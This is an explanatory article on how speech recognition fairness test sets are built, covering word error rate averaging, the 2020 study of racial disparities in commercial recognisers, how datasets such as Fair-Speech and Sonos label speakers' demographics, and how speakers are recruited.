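# Demographic representation in speech recognition test sets: speakers, utterances and small groups

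## How do researchers test whether speech recognition works equally well for everyone?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. It captions videos, transcribes meetings and court hearings, and converts spoken commands to phones and smart speakers into text. Its accuracy varies a good deal with the recording. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that a person reading aloud in a quiet room is much easier to transcribe than two people in conversation or someone on a noisy street. Accuracy also varies with the speaker. A system learns from a large collection of recorded speech, and it tends to do worse with people whose dialect or accent is rare in that collection, or with children if it has learned only from adults.

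A fairness test measures how much worse a speech recognition system works for some groups of speakers than for others. A group is the speakers who share one label, such as women or people aged 18 to 22. Researchers play recordings from many people to the system, count its mistakes, and compare error rates between groups. The gap is the difference in error rate between groups, often between the best and the worst.

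To compare how well a system works for different groups, researchers need a test set with audio that the system has not learned from, a correct transcript of each recording, and labels for the speakers. The transcript comes from human listeners or, if the speakers were reading, from the script. The labels might give an anonymous speaker number, age band, gender, ethnicity or first language. Measuring only overall accuracy doesn't require these labels, and many test sets have few or none.

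### Word error rate

The usual measure of mistakes is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the system's text with the correct transcript, finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and divides that number by the number of words actually spoken:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

Suppose someone says "please call my sister on Tuesday" and the system writes "please call sister on a Thursday".

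| Spoken | please | call | my | sister | on | | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's text | please | call | | sister | on | a | Thursday |
| Error | | | missing | | | added | wrong |

That is three errors in six spoken words, a WER of 50%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. WER also counts every word equally, so the stray "a" raises the rate as much as the error on "Thursday", though only the "Thursday" error sends the caller to the phone on the wrong day. Jurafsky and Martin write that researchers would generally like a measure that gives more weight to words that matter, but have struggled to agree on one that suits every use.

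Before counting errors, researchers usually remove punctuation, "um" and "uh" from both texts and choose one form for pairs such as "I'm" and "I am", so that differences in transcription conventions don't count as mistakes.

*Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) defines the standard word error rate for a whole test set, the pooled rate, as the total number of errors in all the recordings divided by the total number of spoken words.

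### Speakers, utterances, words and hours

Researchers can state the size of a test set in hours of audio, words, utterances or speakers. The number of words is the denominator of the error rate. An utterance is one recorded stretch of speech, scored on its own, and it can be a single word or most of a minute of talk. Only the number of speakers shows how many people the test set includes.

A test set can contain many utterances but few speakers. LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks, has a widely used test portion called "test-clean". It holds 5.4 hours of speech (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*) and 2,620 utterances (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021, *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*). The utterances come from 40 people, so each person supplies an average of about 65.

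Dataset makers tend to advertise how many hours of speech they have collected. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots* that the makers of LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM, a set of TED talks, describe their collections first by size, as 1,000 and 118 hours. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), a questionnaire for people who publish speech data, includes a single question covering hours, speakers and words.

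The choice of unit also changes the error rate. In an invented group of two people, Ana talks a lot and the system transcribes her speech accurately, while Ben says little and the system transcribes his speech badly.

| | Utterances | Words | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Ben | 50 | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Pooling the words gives 75 errors in 1,000 words, a group rate of 7.5%. Averaging the two people's own rates gives 17.5%. In symbols, with $e_s$ errors and $m_s$ words for speaker $s$, and $n$ speakers in the group:

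$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_s e_s}{\sum_s m_s} \qquad\qquad \text{per speaker} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_s \frac{e_s}{m_s}$$

If Ana had the 30% error rate and Ben the 5% rate, the pooled rate would rise to 27.5%, while the per-speaker average would stay at 17.5%.

A third method is to score each utterance and average the scores. If all of Ana's utterances are ten words long and all of Ben's are two, this gives 13.9%. Short recordings make these averages unstable, because a one-word utterance scores either 0% or at least 100%. *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text* (2023) makes this point in explaining one speaker's high average.

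All of these figures are calculated correctly. The pooled rate is the share of words in these recordings that the system got wrong. The per-speaker average is closer to what a fairness test is meant to measure, which is how well the system serves individual members of a group. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that researchers should always average within each speaker first, since otherwise the speakers with the most recordings dominate the group's figure. Researchers do not all do this. Herron and colleagues note that the makers of the Sonos bias dataset defended scoring by utterance as simpler. Per-speaker averaging also has a drawback, since Ben's 30% is based on only 100 words but carries half the weight.

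### What an overall score leaves out

Suppose that 95% of the words in a test set come from a group with a 4% error rate and 5% from a group with a 24% error rate. The overall rate is 5%. If the smaller group's error rate then doubles to 48%, the overall rate rises only to 6.2%, an increase that a developer watching the overall figure might dismiss.

Real test sets can be even more lopsided. Metzger and colleagues point to VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches in which the portion with 15 European accents makes up 29 of about 1,800 transcribed hours. LibriSpeech has a different problem. For its first release, its makers ran a speech recogniser over all the audio, calculated each speaker's WER, and split the speakers roughly in half, putting those with lower error rates in "clean" and the rest in "other". A good score on "clean" therefore shows that a system works well for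 speakers whom an earlier recogniser already transcribed with fewer errors.

The best-known public ranking, the Open ASR Leaderboard, also uses averages. In March 2026 it ranked 86 systems by their average WER across datasets, and the best had 5.42% on short English recordings. Srivastav and colleagues list each dataset's hours, licence, source and speaking style, but not its number of speakers. The ranking for long recordings includes the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), 159 hours of interviews with African American speakers, but averages its results with those for TED talks and company earnings calls. Visitors can also sort the systems by their score on a single dataset, so those who know what CORAAL is can compare systems on it.

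Developers' own testing has a similar gap. Metzger and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025. Of the 61 evaluations in those reports, only 12 accounted for differences in accent.

Researchers often cannot break a benchmark down by group because the labels are missing. Herron and colleagues say many of the most prominent test sets have this problem. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites a 2020 count by Garnerin and colleagues, who found that over a third of 66 open speech corpora had no information on speakers' gender. Of the seven datasets in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026), some include the speaker's sex or an identifier for each speaker, and others include only the transcript. Without identifiers, researchers cannot compute a per-speaker average or tell how many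 people are in the set.

Even when a test set has demographic labels, they may be incomplete or unreliable. Common Voice is a multilingual collection in which volunteers record themselves and may fill in a profile. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that 98% of speakers in the Pashto data gave no gender, so researchers cannot use it to compare men and women. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) checked 200 random Common Voice profiles against how the voices sounded and found a mismatch in 23% of them, 18% over age and 5% over gender. Some of those mismatches may be the listeners' mistakes, since age is hard to judge from a voice, but a researcher comparing age groups could not tell which.

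### The 2020 study that made the issue prominent

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which later studies often cite, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The interviews with Black speakers came from CORAAL, and those with white speakers came from Voices of California, a similar collection from that state. Human experts had transcribed both.

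The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They also cleaned the transcripts, for example changing "aks" to "ask" because none of the systems would write "aks". After matching Black and white speakers' snippets on age, gender and snippet length, they had 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, 19.8 hours in all. The Black speakers' snippets contained 104,486 words and the white speakers' 98,653.

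Averaged over the five systems, the WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or 35 and 19 errors for every 100 words. Every system made many more errors on Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had a WER of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 0.45 and 0.23. Black men had the highest WER at 0.41, followed by Black women at 0.30, white men at 0.21 and white women at 0.17. If a transcript with a WER above 0.5 counts as useless, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers' had useless transcripts.

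To find the cause of the gap, Koenecke and colleagues first looked at vocabulary and grammar. The systems' vocabularies covered 98 to 99% of the words used by each group, and publicly available language models, which predict the next word in a text, predicted the Black speakers' transcripts slightly better than the white speakers'. The team then compared error rates on 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said, word for word. The error rates were lower on these phrases, but still about twice as high for the Black speakers. This suggests that the gap comes from the part of the system that handles sound, and the team thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers.

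These error rates come from systems of 2019 and 2020 that have long been superseded, so 0.35 does not describe the accuracy of a current product, but later studies still find gaps between groups. In a later study of home-care patients, Amazon's transcription service had a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review of the field. When Metzger and colleagues ran their 16 systems on eight datasets of accented English, the gap between the standard accent and the worst-recognised one had narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, compared larger and smaller versions of the same models on CORAAL. The larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors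 overall but did not consistently handle two features of African American English better. One of these features, shortening words such as "test" to "tes'", mostly caused an error in that word alone and barely changed the WER, so even a group's own error rate can miss a regular failure.

The 2020 figures are averages over snippets, not people. The published counts work out to about 29 snippets per Black speaker and 51 per white speaker, and speakers with more snippets than that had more influence on the result. Snippets from one person also share that person's voice and accent, so 2,141 of them provide much less information than 2,141 snippets from different people would.

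Splitting the results by place leaves few speakers in each group. The Black speakers came from Princeville, North Carolina (21 people), Washington, DC (39) and Rochester, New York (13), and the white speakers from Sacramento (17) and Humboldt County (25). The median WER was 0.38 in Princeville and 0.31 in Washington, but 0.20 in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 0.18. A linguist coded 50 snippets from each of the three eastern sites and found features of African American English most often in Princeville and least often in Rochester, which fits the error rates. Black speakers in Rochester may use fewer of these features in general, or only these 13 may. Koenecke and colleagues wrote that they could not tell which, with so few speakers in each place. The same doubt applies to any comparison between groups with few speakers, however many hours or utterances it uses.

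## Which groups are speakers sorted into, and who assigns the labels?

Three test sets built for comparing groups of English speakers are still in use in 2026, and their makers chose different categories. Fair-Speech, from Meta, contains voice commands from 593 paid participants in the United States, who answered prompts, such as how they would search for a song, in their own words (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*). The Sonos bias dataset, from a maker of smart speakers, contains music requests that 1,038 people read from a script (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024, *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset*). Casual Conversations, also from Meta, contains videos of 3,011 paid participants chatting about various topics. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021, *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*) built it largely for computer vision,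 and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021, *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*) added transcripts so that researchers could also test speech recognition on it.

| | Fair-Speech | Sonos | Casual Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–22, 23–30, 31–45, 46–65 | 9–16, 17–28, 29–41, 42–54, 55–100 | 18–30, 31–45, 46–85 |
| Gender | female, male | female, male | female, male, other |
| Ethnicity | seven groups | two groups, for 98 speakers only | none; six skin types instead |
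| Income | three bands | none | none |
| First language | English or not, plus the name of the language | no separate label; two of eight "dialectal regions" are for non-native speakers | none |

### Age

A 30-year-old belongs to the 23–30 band in Fair-Speech, the 29–41 band in Sonos and the 18–30 band in Casual Conversations. The "youngest group" might mean people aged 18 to 22 or children aged 9 to 16, so researchers can't simply combine findings about young speakers from different test sets.

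Herron and colleagues think many of these boundaries are useless. Citing research on ageing, they write that voices change little in middle age, so splitting middle-aged adults adds groups but hardly any information. Splitting can also mislead, because an extra band may happen to differ from its neighbours in ethnicity or gender, which produces a gap that looks like an effect of age. Extra bands also leave fewer speakers in groups defined by several labels at once, such as Hispanic women over 55. Fair-Speech's categories give 336 possible combinations (4 × 2 × 7 × 3 × 2) for 593 speakers. A single band for all adults would give 84.

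Herron and colleagues treat a gap between two middle-aged bands as a warning that something other than age is involved. On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v2, an older model, had a word error rate of 7.48% for speakers aged 31 to 45 and 3.65% for those aged 46 to 65. When Herron and colleagues tested similar models and compared only groups that matched on every other label, the age differences disappeared.

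Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues (2023) measured the voices of 12,901 Icelanders in *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans*, and their results support the argument better for men than for women. Men's pitch stays at about 124 Hz until around age 60 and then rises. Women's pitch falls steadily, from about 223 Hz in their twenties to 197 Hz at 60, and then levels off. That fall is about a quarter of the difference between young women's and men's pitch. Speech recognisers already have to handle the full difference, so the fall may cause few errors, though the researchers did not test this. Another objection is that each generation has its own vocabulary. This could matter in Fair-Speech, where speakers chose their words, but much less in Sonos, where they read them. Neither objection is a reason to put a boundary at 30 or 45. The one clear turning point in the Icelandic data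 is around 60, where none of the three test sets has a boundary.

Voices differ most in childhood and old age. Children have higher-pitched voices and less stable pronunciation, according to *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with separate test sets for children and older adults. Their voices deepen at puberty because the vocal folds grow, according to *Flexible voices*. Older people's voices can be quieter, breathier, hoarser and slower, according to *Back to Basics* (2026), which covers speech recognition for voice assistants. Fair-Speech includes neither children nor anyone over 65. It dropped its band for people aged 66 and over because the band had too few speakers.

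The Sonos dataset groups its youngest and oldest speakers into very wide age bands. The 9–16 band spans puberty, and the 55–100 band puts people in their fifties with people in their nineties. Sekkat and colleagues found that a demonstration system performed worst on the 9–16 band and best on the 55–100 band. Its odds of getting a request exactly right were 1.7 times as high for the oldest band as for speakers aged 17 to 28. That would be surprising if the oldest band held many people over 75, and much less so if most were under 65, but the published bands don't show which. Narrower bands would help only partly, because people age differently. *Presbylarynx Revisited*, a review of the ageing larynx, reports that acoustic measurements overlap between older people with and without voice symptoms.

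Other researchers have regrouped the Sonos age bands. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) describes the middle-aged bands as arbitrary and merges them into one adult group, keeping children separate. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) changes the bands to 9–28, 29–54 and 55–100 to make the data comparable with Common Voice. Grouping nine-year-olds with 28-year-olds hides the age difference that phonetics gives most reason to expect, between children and adults. The split that best fits the phonetic argument is not from any of the three test sets. *Nuha-Speech* (2026), an Arabic speech model, was trained to recognise age using the groups under 18, 18 to 60, and over 60.

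The label "older" can also depend on more than age. The English speakers in the older group of *Back to Basics* are 50 or above, and the researchers then selected by hand the recordings in which ageing was the dominant feature. The error rate for this group therefore describes people who sound old and is a poor guide to the error rate for the average 55-year-old.

### Gender

Fair-Speech and Sonos have two gender labels. Sekkat and colleagues, who made Sonos, acknowledge that a binary variable cannot capture gender. Veliche and colleagues left recordings from non-binary speakers out of Fair-Speech because they had too few and did not want to show skewed results. Casual Conversations also has an "other" label, which 0.1% of participants chose, or about three people.

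Offering more gender options does not always bring in more transgender or non-binary speakers. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six English datasets and found that between 0 and 1.4% of speakers in each had a label such as transgender or non-binary. The highest share was in the second version of Casual Conversations, which has five options: cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman and non-binary. Common Voice offers both "transgender" and "non-binary", but none of the 94,911 speakers counted had chosen either. The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus lets people describe their gender in their own words, and one of its 122 speakers gave a description other than male or female.

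The options can also force speakers to pick only one of several labels that apply to them. Common Voice allows only one answer, so a trans woman has to choose between "transgender" and "female/feminine", and her choice slightly affects the error rate for women. One of the two datasets that Sheppard and colleagues studied for comparison, a collection of 20 masculine and transmasculine voices, let speakers describe themselves in their own words, and speakers combined trans, non-binary and masculine in one description.

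### Ethnicity, and skin tone in its place

Fair-Speech has seven ethnic groups: white, Black, Hispanic or Latino, Asian (including South Asian), Middle Eastern or North African, Native American (including Alaska Native), and Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiian).

The seven groups add up to 593, the total number of speakers, so each speaker has a single label, and someone who is both Black and Hispanic is counted in only one of those groups.

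Sonos originally had no ethnicity labels. Sekkat and colleagues could not measure differences between ethnic groups without them, so they ran a second round of recruitment for white and African American speakers. It brought in 98 adults, 50 from one group and 48 from the other. (The text and a table in the appendix disagree about which group has 50.) The other 940 speakers have no ethnicity label. Herron and colleagues point out that researchers therefore cannot check whether ethnicity is evenly spread across the rest of the data. If error rates were higher for Southern speakers than for Western ones, nobody could tell whether this was because the two regions had different shares of Black speakers.

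Hazirbas and colleagues decided against ethnicity labels for Casual Conversations, arguing that raters might have unconscious biases and that a person's apparent ethnicity may differ from their actual one. That is a good reason not to let strangers guess, but the team could have asked the participants, as it did for age and gender. Instead, eight raters looked at frames from each person's videos and chose one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which are defined by how skin reacts to the sun and run from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which never does. Votes that raters were unsure about counted as half, and the type with the most votes was used. The scale is lopsided, with three types for white skin, two for brown and one for black.

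Liu and colleagues grouped speakers by skin tone, a label that makes more sense for testing face recognition, because a microphone doesn't capture it. They concede that a label based on how people look is a poor way to study differences in how they sound. They used it because the labels already existed and because they expected skin tone to correlate with other characteristics that do affect speech recognition.

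Their results, from 2021 models, show how hard it is to interpret skin type as a stand-in for dialect. If people with darker skin reliably spoke a dialect that the systems handled badly, error rates should have been highest for types V and VI. That was roughly true of the weakest model, trained only on audiobooks, whose WER was 27.5% for type I, 37.5% for type V and 37.2% for type VI. The most accurate model also had its lowest WER for type I, at 6.9%, but its highest was for type III, at 9.0%, compared with 8.9% for type V and 8.8% for type VI. The videos come from Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond, and a Cuban American from Miami could have the same skin type as an Italian American from Richmond but speak quite differently, so a developer who learns that type III has the highest error rate still doesn't know whose speech to collect.

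### Income, under the heading "Geographic variation"

Fair-Speech is the only one of the three test sets with income labels, which are "Low" (up to $50,000 a year), "Medium" ($50,000 to $100,000) and "Affluent" (above $100,000). Veliche and colleagues label these bands "Geographic variation" in their tables and use the same phrase in their abstract. Meta's web page for the dataset lists the same information under "Socio-Economic Background" and says participants reported their household income level.

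The published results group speakers into low, medium and affluent bands, but their heading suggests regional accents. Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 5.4% for the low band, 6.38% for the medium band and 3.62% for the affluent band, which a reader could mistake for differences between parts of the country. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) calls the same three classes "socio-economic background", so someone comparing the two papers might not notice that they share a variable.

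The heading also doesn't make clear whose income the bands describe. Veliche and colleagues write about what people earn, while Meta's page refers to households. A student who lives with wealthy parents would be "Low" by personal income and "Affluent" by household income. The bands also don't adjust for household size or the local cost of living.

Income can stand in for other influences on a recording, such as the speaker's schooling and dialect, the quality of the phone's microphone and how quiet the room is. Herron and colleagues mention that low-income speakers in Fair-Speech are more likely to record with background noise or old equipment. According to Meta's page, participants also reported their education, which could help separate some of these influences, but Veliche and colleagues do not break down their results by it.

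### First language and region

The main language comparison in Fair-Speech is between L1 speakers, whose first language is English, and L2 speakers, whose first language is not. The dataset also names each L2 speaker's first language, most often Spanish or Mandarin, but Veliche and colleagues compare only L1 with L2. This groups Spanish and Mandarin speakers together, although their English accents differ and a system could recognize one well and the other badly.

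Other collections record each speaker's first language. In the Speech Accent Archive, people with many first languages read the same English paragraph. *VIBE* (2026), a test of bias in AI models that take audio, uses 406 speakers from the archive, covering its six most common first languages other than English. It also uses L2-ARCTIC, which has only four speakers for each of six first languages. Groups based on named languages are easier to interpret than the large groups a yes/no split produces, but they are often tiny. First language also adds less information when it overlaps with ethnicity. Herron and colleagues found that in Fair-Speech, all the native Mandarin speakers have the Asian label and almost all the native Spanish speakers have the Hispanic one, so the two kinds of label largely sort those speakers into the same groups.

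Sekkat and colleagues included non-native speakers in a Sonos variable called dialectal region instead of adding a separate label for first language. The variable has eight values. Six are parts of the United States: Southern, Western, Inland North, New England, Mid-Atlantic and Midland. The other two, LatinX and Asian, depend on where someone comes from. A LatinX speaker comes from a Latin American country and has Spanish as a first language. This leaves out Brazilians whose first language is Portuguese and Mexican Americans who grew up speaking English, many of whom speak Chicano English, a dialect that shares features with the accents of the LatinX group. An English-speaking Mexican American from Los Angeles would presumably count as Western.

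Sekkat and colleagues label speakers as Asian if they come from Southern or Eastern Asia and their first language is an Asian one, so native speakers of Hindi, Korean and Japanese all share a label. They attribute this to time and budget, and write that Indian English should probably have been separate. The Asian group had the worst results in the dataset, and speakers from each of the six American regions had about three times its odds of having a request understood exactly. Because the label is shared, readers can't tell whether the problem affects Indian speakers, Korean speakers or everyone in the group. Older evidence suggests that Indian English should have had its own label. In *Artie Bias Corpus*, Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues (2020) tested Mozilla's speech recogniser, DeepSpeech, on a subset of Common Voice. It got 40.5% of characters wrong for Indian English and 21.5% for US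 English.

### Why dialect is not the same as ethnicity

A dialect is a way of speaking, with its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary, while an ethnicity label records which group a person belongs to. The two often go together, but many people have the label without the dialect. Sekkat and colleagues note that not all African Americans speak African American Vernacular English, which they call a social dialect because it is not tied to a place. In the 2020 study of commercial systems, the 13 Black speakers from Rochester used the dialect's features least and had error rates close to those of white speakers. Herron and colleagues conclude from this that race alone does not explain the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers.

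A comparison by ethnicity therefore depends on how many speakers in the test set use the dialect. Suppose a system has a 12% error rate for Black speakers who use the dialect and 4% for those who don't. The group's error rate is 8% if half of the Black speakers in the test set use the dialect and 10.4% if 80% do, although the system is the same.

Ethnicity and dialect labels can't replace each other. Ethnicity labels are needed to test for discrimination, that is, whether Black customers get worse service than white customers. To fix the problem, developers need to measure dialect so they can tell which features of speech cause the errors. Region can't replace either label, since a Black and a white speaker from Atlanta would both be Southern in Sonos.

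### Self-report, annotators and volunteers

In Fair-Speech and Sonos, paid participants supplied all the labels themselves. People generally know their own age, ethnicity and first language better than an observer could, but nobody checks the answers, and some questions are harder than others. For Sonos, Sekkat and colleagues could not listen to the speakers to confirm their dialects. Partly for that reason, they asked about home country and native language, which participants can report more easily than dialect. In Fair-Speech, participants said whether they considered themselves native English speakers, and someone who spoke Spanish at home and English at school could reasonably answer either way.

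Annotators are less reliable for some labels than for others. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports annotators' agreement about people in photographs as kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for gender, 0.44 for age and 0.24 for the six Fitzpatrick skin types, but rose to 0.59 when the researchers grouped the skin types into lighter and darker. The raters for Casual Conversations had an easier task, with several frames of each person and eight votes to combine, but adjacent skin types are hard to tell apart in any picture.

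Labels from outside annotators are sometimes appropriate. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) recommends self-reported labels for studying how a system treats people with a given identity, and outside annotators for studying how it treats people perceived in a certain way. For speech, listeners could rate how strong an accent sounds, which may predict errors better than the speaker's country of birth, but they would be poor judges of ethnicity.

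Common Voice relies on volunteers, who may leave the demographic questions blank. Until 2022 they chose their accent from a fixed list, and since then they can also describe it in their own words. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, sorted the English entries into 164 distinct accents, only 16 of which came from the list. Volunteers had written "Midwestern United States" in about ten different ways, and one described their accent as "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" (Received Pronunciation, a prestigious British accent). These descriptions are more detailed than a fixed list, but they produce very small groups. *FairSSD* (2024), a study of bias in synthetic speech detectors, found more than 100 accent labels in Common Voice, many with fewer than 100 recordings each.

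Blank answers are a bigger problem. In the Artie Bias Corpus, 562 of the 1,712 recordings (33%) have no accent label, slightly more than the 558 labelled as US English. Meyer and colleagues had already left out recordings with no labels at all, so the share without an accent label was higher in the original data.

The blanks are probably not spread evenly. The list had no option for a non-native accent, and Meyer and colleagues had the impression that a large percentage of the speakers had one. They thought these speakers might have chosen "other" or left the question blank. If so, researchers who drop the unlabelled recordings would remove many non-native speakers, for whom a speech recogniser may well work worst, and would underestimate the gaps between accents.

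## How are the speakers recruited, and why do some groups stay small?

Test set developers can recruit speakers until every group reaches a target, pay whoever signs up and count the groups afterwards, accept volunteers, or reuse recordings made for another purpose. These methods produce very different group sizes, and even the most careful one has left some groups with only a few speakers.

### Proportional and equal samples

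Before recruiting anyone, the makers of a test set need to decide what mix of speakers they want. A proportional sample has the same mix as the population, so a group that makes up 1% of the population supplies 1% of the speakers. An equal sample has the same number of speakers from each group.

A proportional sample suits questions about the average user, such as how many words a product will get wrong across all its customers. It is a poor way to compare groups. Suppose a test set has 600 speakers and its makers want to compare a group that makes up 10% of the population with everyone else. A proportional sample has 60 speakers from the small group and 540 others, and an equal sample has 300 of each. If error rates vary from person to person by the same amount in both groups, the uncertainty in the gap is proportional to

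$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of speakers in the two groups. This comes to 0.136 for the proportional sample and 0.082 for the equal one. The proportional sample would need about 1,670 speakers to match the equal sample's 600. Adding speakers only to the large group hardly helps, because the 1/60 for the small group stays the same. Even with a million speakers in the large group, the figure would fall only to 0.129.

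If a test set has the same number of speakers from each group, researchers can still estimate the average error rate across users by multiplying each group's error rate by its share of the population and adding up the results. Weighting can't make up for a small group in a proportional sample, because giving six speakers more weight adds no information about how the system performs on other people in that group.

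If the standard deviation of error rates is twice as large in one group as in another, the most precise comparison uses twice as many speakers from that group as from the other. The speakers within each group should also resemble the whole group, for instance in the share who use a particular dialect. Sekkat and colleagues state that their analysis of the Sonos data assumes the speakers are representative of their groups. Meeting a recruitment target for the number of speakers can't guarantee this.

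### Recruiting to a target

The Sonos dataset comes closest to an equal sample by design. Sekkat and colleagues had a data collection company hire 1,080 speakers, later cut to just under 1,040 for quality reasons. Two genders, five age bands and eight dialectal regions make 80 combined groups, such as LatinX girls aged 9 to 16. The team set a minimum number of speakers per group and a minimum amount of audio per speaker. They do not publish the minimum number of speakers, but an equal split would have put about 13 in each group.

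A minimum ensures less balance than an equal split, because recruiters can stop at the minimum for people who are hard to find and go well past it for the rest. In the Sonos test portion, women and younger people are overrepresented, and the LatinX and Asian groups are smaller than most of the others. The minimum also applied to the whole dataset, but researchers compare groups on the test portion, which has 572 speakers. People aged 55 and over supplied about 2% of the Asian speakers' recordings there, or roughly 100. The average adult in the dataset made 193 recordings, so the test portion probably contains only one Asian speaker aged 55 or over, which would leave either older Asian men or older Asian women unrepresented.

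*FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) describes another test set, which Axon Enterprise, a maker of police body cameras, built with researchers at Texas A&M University and Rice University. It covers police uses such as transcribing body-camera audio and dictated reports. More than 2,300 native English speakers took part, mostly by reading scripts into a phone app. The team collected data in several rounds, tracked how much it had for each group, and then sought out people from the groups that had too little data.

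Wang and colleagues wanted balance across pairs of labels as well as single ones, with about as many recordings from Asian women as from Caucasian women, for example. They measured the balance across combined groups with KL divergence, a statistic that is zero when every group has the same amount and rises as the spread becomes less even. FairLENS was much closer to even than Casual Conversations or TIMIT, an older collection.

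The groups in FairLENS are far from equal in size. In its largest part, where people speak alone, Caucasian adults aged 19 to 55 supplied 854 recordings and Asian people aged 56 and over supplied 35. Speakers in that part averaged about five recordings each, so the 35 probably came from six or seven people. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count every combination of two labels in this part as having enough data. The total of 2,300 speakers covers four separate datasets for different kinds of recording, the largest of which has 911 speakers.

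The more realistic recordings have fewer speakers. For the dialogues, body cameras recorded pairs of people acting out scripts in person, some indoors and some outdoors. About 250 people took part in each setting, compared with more than 900 in each of the solo datasets. Many combinations, such as a teenager talking to a senior, had too few recordings to analyse and were grouped as "Other".

### Paying whoever signs up

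Meta collected Fair-Speech through a vendor. Veliche and colleagues report the resulting mix of speakers but mention no targets for any group. Of the 593 speakers, 105 (about 18%) are Native American or Alaska Native, although these groups make up roughly 3% of the US population. Only 17 are Middle Eastern or North African. It is unlikely that so many Native American speakers signed up by chance, so the vendor may well have had targets and missed some of them.

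Paid recording work also attracts some people more than others. More than half of the Fair-Speech speakers are in the lowest income band, and few people earning over $100,000 a year are likely to record voice commands for a modest fee. The dataset's lack of speakers over 65 probably has a similar cause. Meta's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* (2023), which announced the dataset, also reports results for people aged 66 to 85 from other test data, so older speakers could be found.

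The mix of speakers also depends on where the vendor recruits. Meta (2023) used vendors in seven countries for the second version of Casual Conversations, and the ratio of men to women was considerably higher among participants in India than in the other countries.

### Volunteers

Common Voice accepts recordings from anyone with a microphone and an internet connection, so its mix of speakers depends on who hears about the project and has time for it. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) found that in the Pashto part of the collection, people in their twenties and thirties had made 79% of the recordings and people aged 60 and over less than 0.1%. The paper attributes this to crowdsourcing, which disproportionately attracts younger people who are used to being online, and adds that the imbalance may become permanent unless the organisers actively seek out other speakers.

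The English part is much larger, but far fewer of its speakers are useful for comparing groups. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* used a version with 98,579 speakers. Of these, 36% gave no age, and 39% either gave no gender or chose a label other than male or female. About 11,200 speakers, or one in nine, remained after the researchers removed those whose labels they couldn't use. Of the remaining speakers, 80% were men and 56% were in the youngest of three age bands.

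The Artie Bias Corpus shows how this carries over into a test set. Meyer and colleagues started with the test portion of the June 2019 English Common Voice release and kept the 1,903 recordings with at least one demographic label. The speakers had therefore selected themselves twice, by volunteering and by filling in the form. After checking, 1,712 recordings remained, 1,431 by men and 257 by women. Most came from young people, especially those in their twenties. No accent other than American, Indian and English had as many as 50 recordings.

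Checking the recordings could have made this worse. Meyer and colleagues listened to every recording themselves and removed 167 whose transcripts they judged to be wrong. The researchers were all native speakers of American English, who might be quicker to reject recordings in accents they found hard to follow. They looked for such a pattern in their rejections and found no strong evidence of one.

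A very large collection can include a useful number of speakers from even its rarest groups. *VAANI* (2026) describes a collection of speech from 158,441 people across India, 53% of them women and 47% men. Most are young, and nearly three-quarters have finished secondary school or have a degree, so older and less educated people are underrepresented. The 0.04% who gave their gender as "other" are still about 60 people, roughly as many as the Hispanic speakers in Fair-Speech. Few makers of test sets can afford to recruit on that scale.

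### Reusing existing recordings

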